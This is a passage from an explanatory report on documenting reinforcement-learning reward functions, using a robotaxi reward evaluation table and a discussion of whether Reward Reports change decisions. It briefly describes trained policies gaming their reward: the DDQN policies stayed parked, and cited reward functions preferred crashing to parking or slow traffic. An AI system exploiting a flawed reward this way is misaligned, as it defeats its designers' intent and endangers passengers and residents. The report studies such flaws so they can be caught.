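| Version 2 (crash −1,995) | Safety TAC 1; 2,000 km per collision; fails the risk test |
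| Version 3 (crash −74,995) | Safety TAC 1; 75,000 km per collision; passes both tests |
| Version 3 on held-back pairs | 10 correct and 2 tied (TAC 0.91), so it fails; both ties are between a smooth trip and one with hard braking |
| Version 3 on the estate | TAC 1 for passengers, 0.33 for residents and 0.33 for the operator |
| Unresolved disagreements | How to get past the estate; eight residents want a stricter safety level |
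| Policies trained on version 3 | PPO and DDQN, five runs each, in a simulator of the town, with a discount factor of 0.9999 in the algorithms. The best PPO policy had no crashes in 22,500 new trips. Every DDQN policy stayed parked, which scores less than arriving, so the fault lies in the training |
| Decision | Not approved for the road; add a term for comfort and test version 4 on new held-back pairs |
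| Conditions for re-evaluation | Any crash or near miss; a change to the function, the time step or the roads; average trips shorter than 10 km; otherwise every six months |

Version 3 passes the risk test only because the designer calculated its crash return from the pass mark, so the held-back pairs are better evidence. They also show that a term for comfort is missing.

The low scores on the estate reflect the conflict between the groups, so they are only weak evidence against the function. But recording them lets others see that version 3 favors the passengers and decide whether it should.

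The condition on trip length is easy to overlook. The function gives the same reward for each arrival, whatever the distance, so with 5 km trips it would make a crash every 37,500 km acceptable. An operator who moved the taxis to a smaller town with trips of that length would halve the acceptable distance between crashes without changing the reward function.

### Whether paperwork changes decisions

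There is some evidence that a completed form can make a poor function look well tested. The most fully described driving paper had a function that preferred crashing to parking, and the Project Flow report runs to six versions and doesn't mention that its reward can favour a crash over slow traffic. Readers can see that a field is blank, but they may mistake a confident answer for a tested one. The best protection is to have someone outside the design team recalculate some of the entries, and to include tests that the function could fail.

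There is little evidence that documentation leads to better decisions. In the hypothetical Project Flow example, officials use the log to trace residents' complaints about diesel vehicles on their streets to the traffic controller. But the controller's odd behaviour around diesel vehicles appears in the log on 1 April, more than ten weeks before the complaints force an emergency meeting. Gilbert and colleagues based the MovieLens report on a published history of the site, so it couldn't have influenced the changes it lists. BlenderBot 3 had received no updates by January 2023. According to the project's website, Reward Reports, many questions remain about how well the framework suits different applications.

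The closest experimental evidence comes from the first user study of TAC, in which practitioners chose the better of two functions far more often when they could see the scores. This suggests that accurate, clearly visible evaluation results can change a designer's choice. It doesn't show that a long document would have the same effect, especially if nobody opens it until something goes wrong. Nobody seems to have run a direct test, which would give two sets of design teams the same task, have only one set keep a record, and count the flawed functions each set approves.
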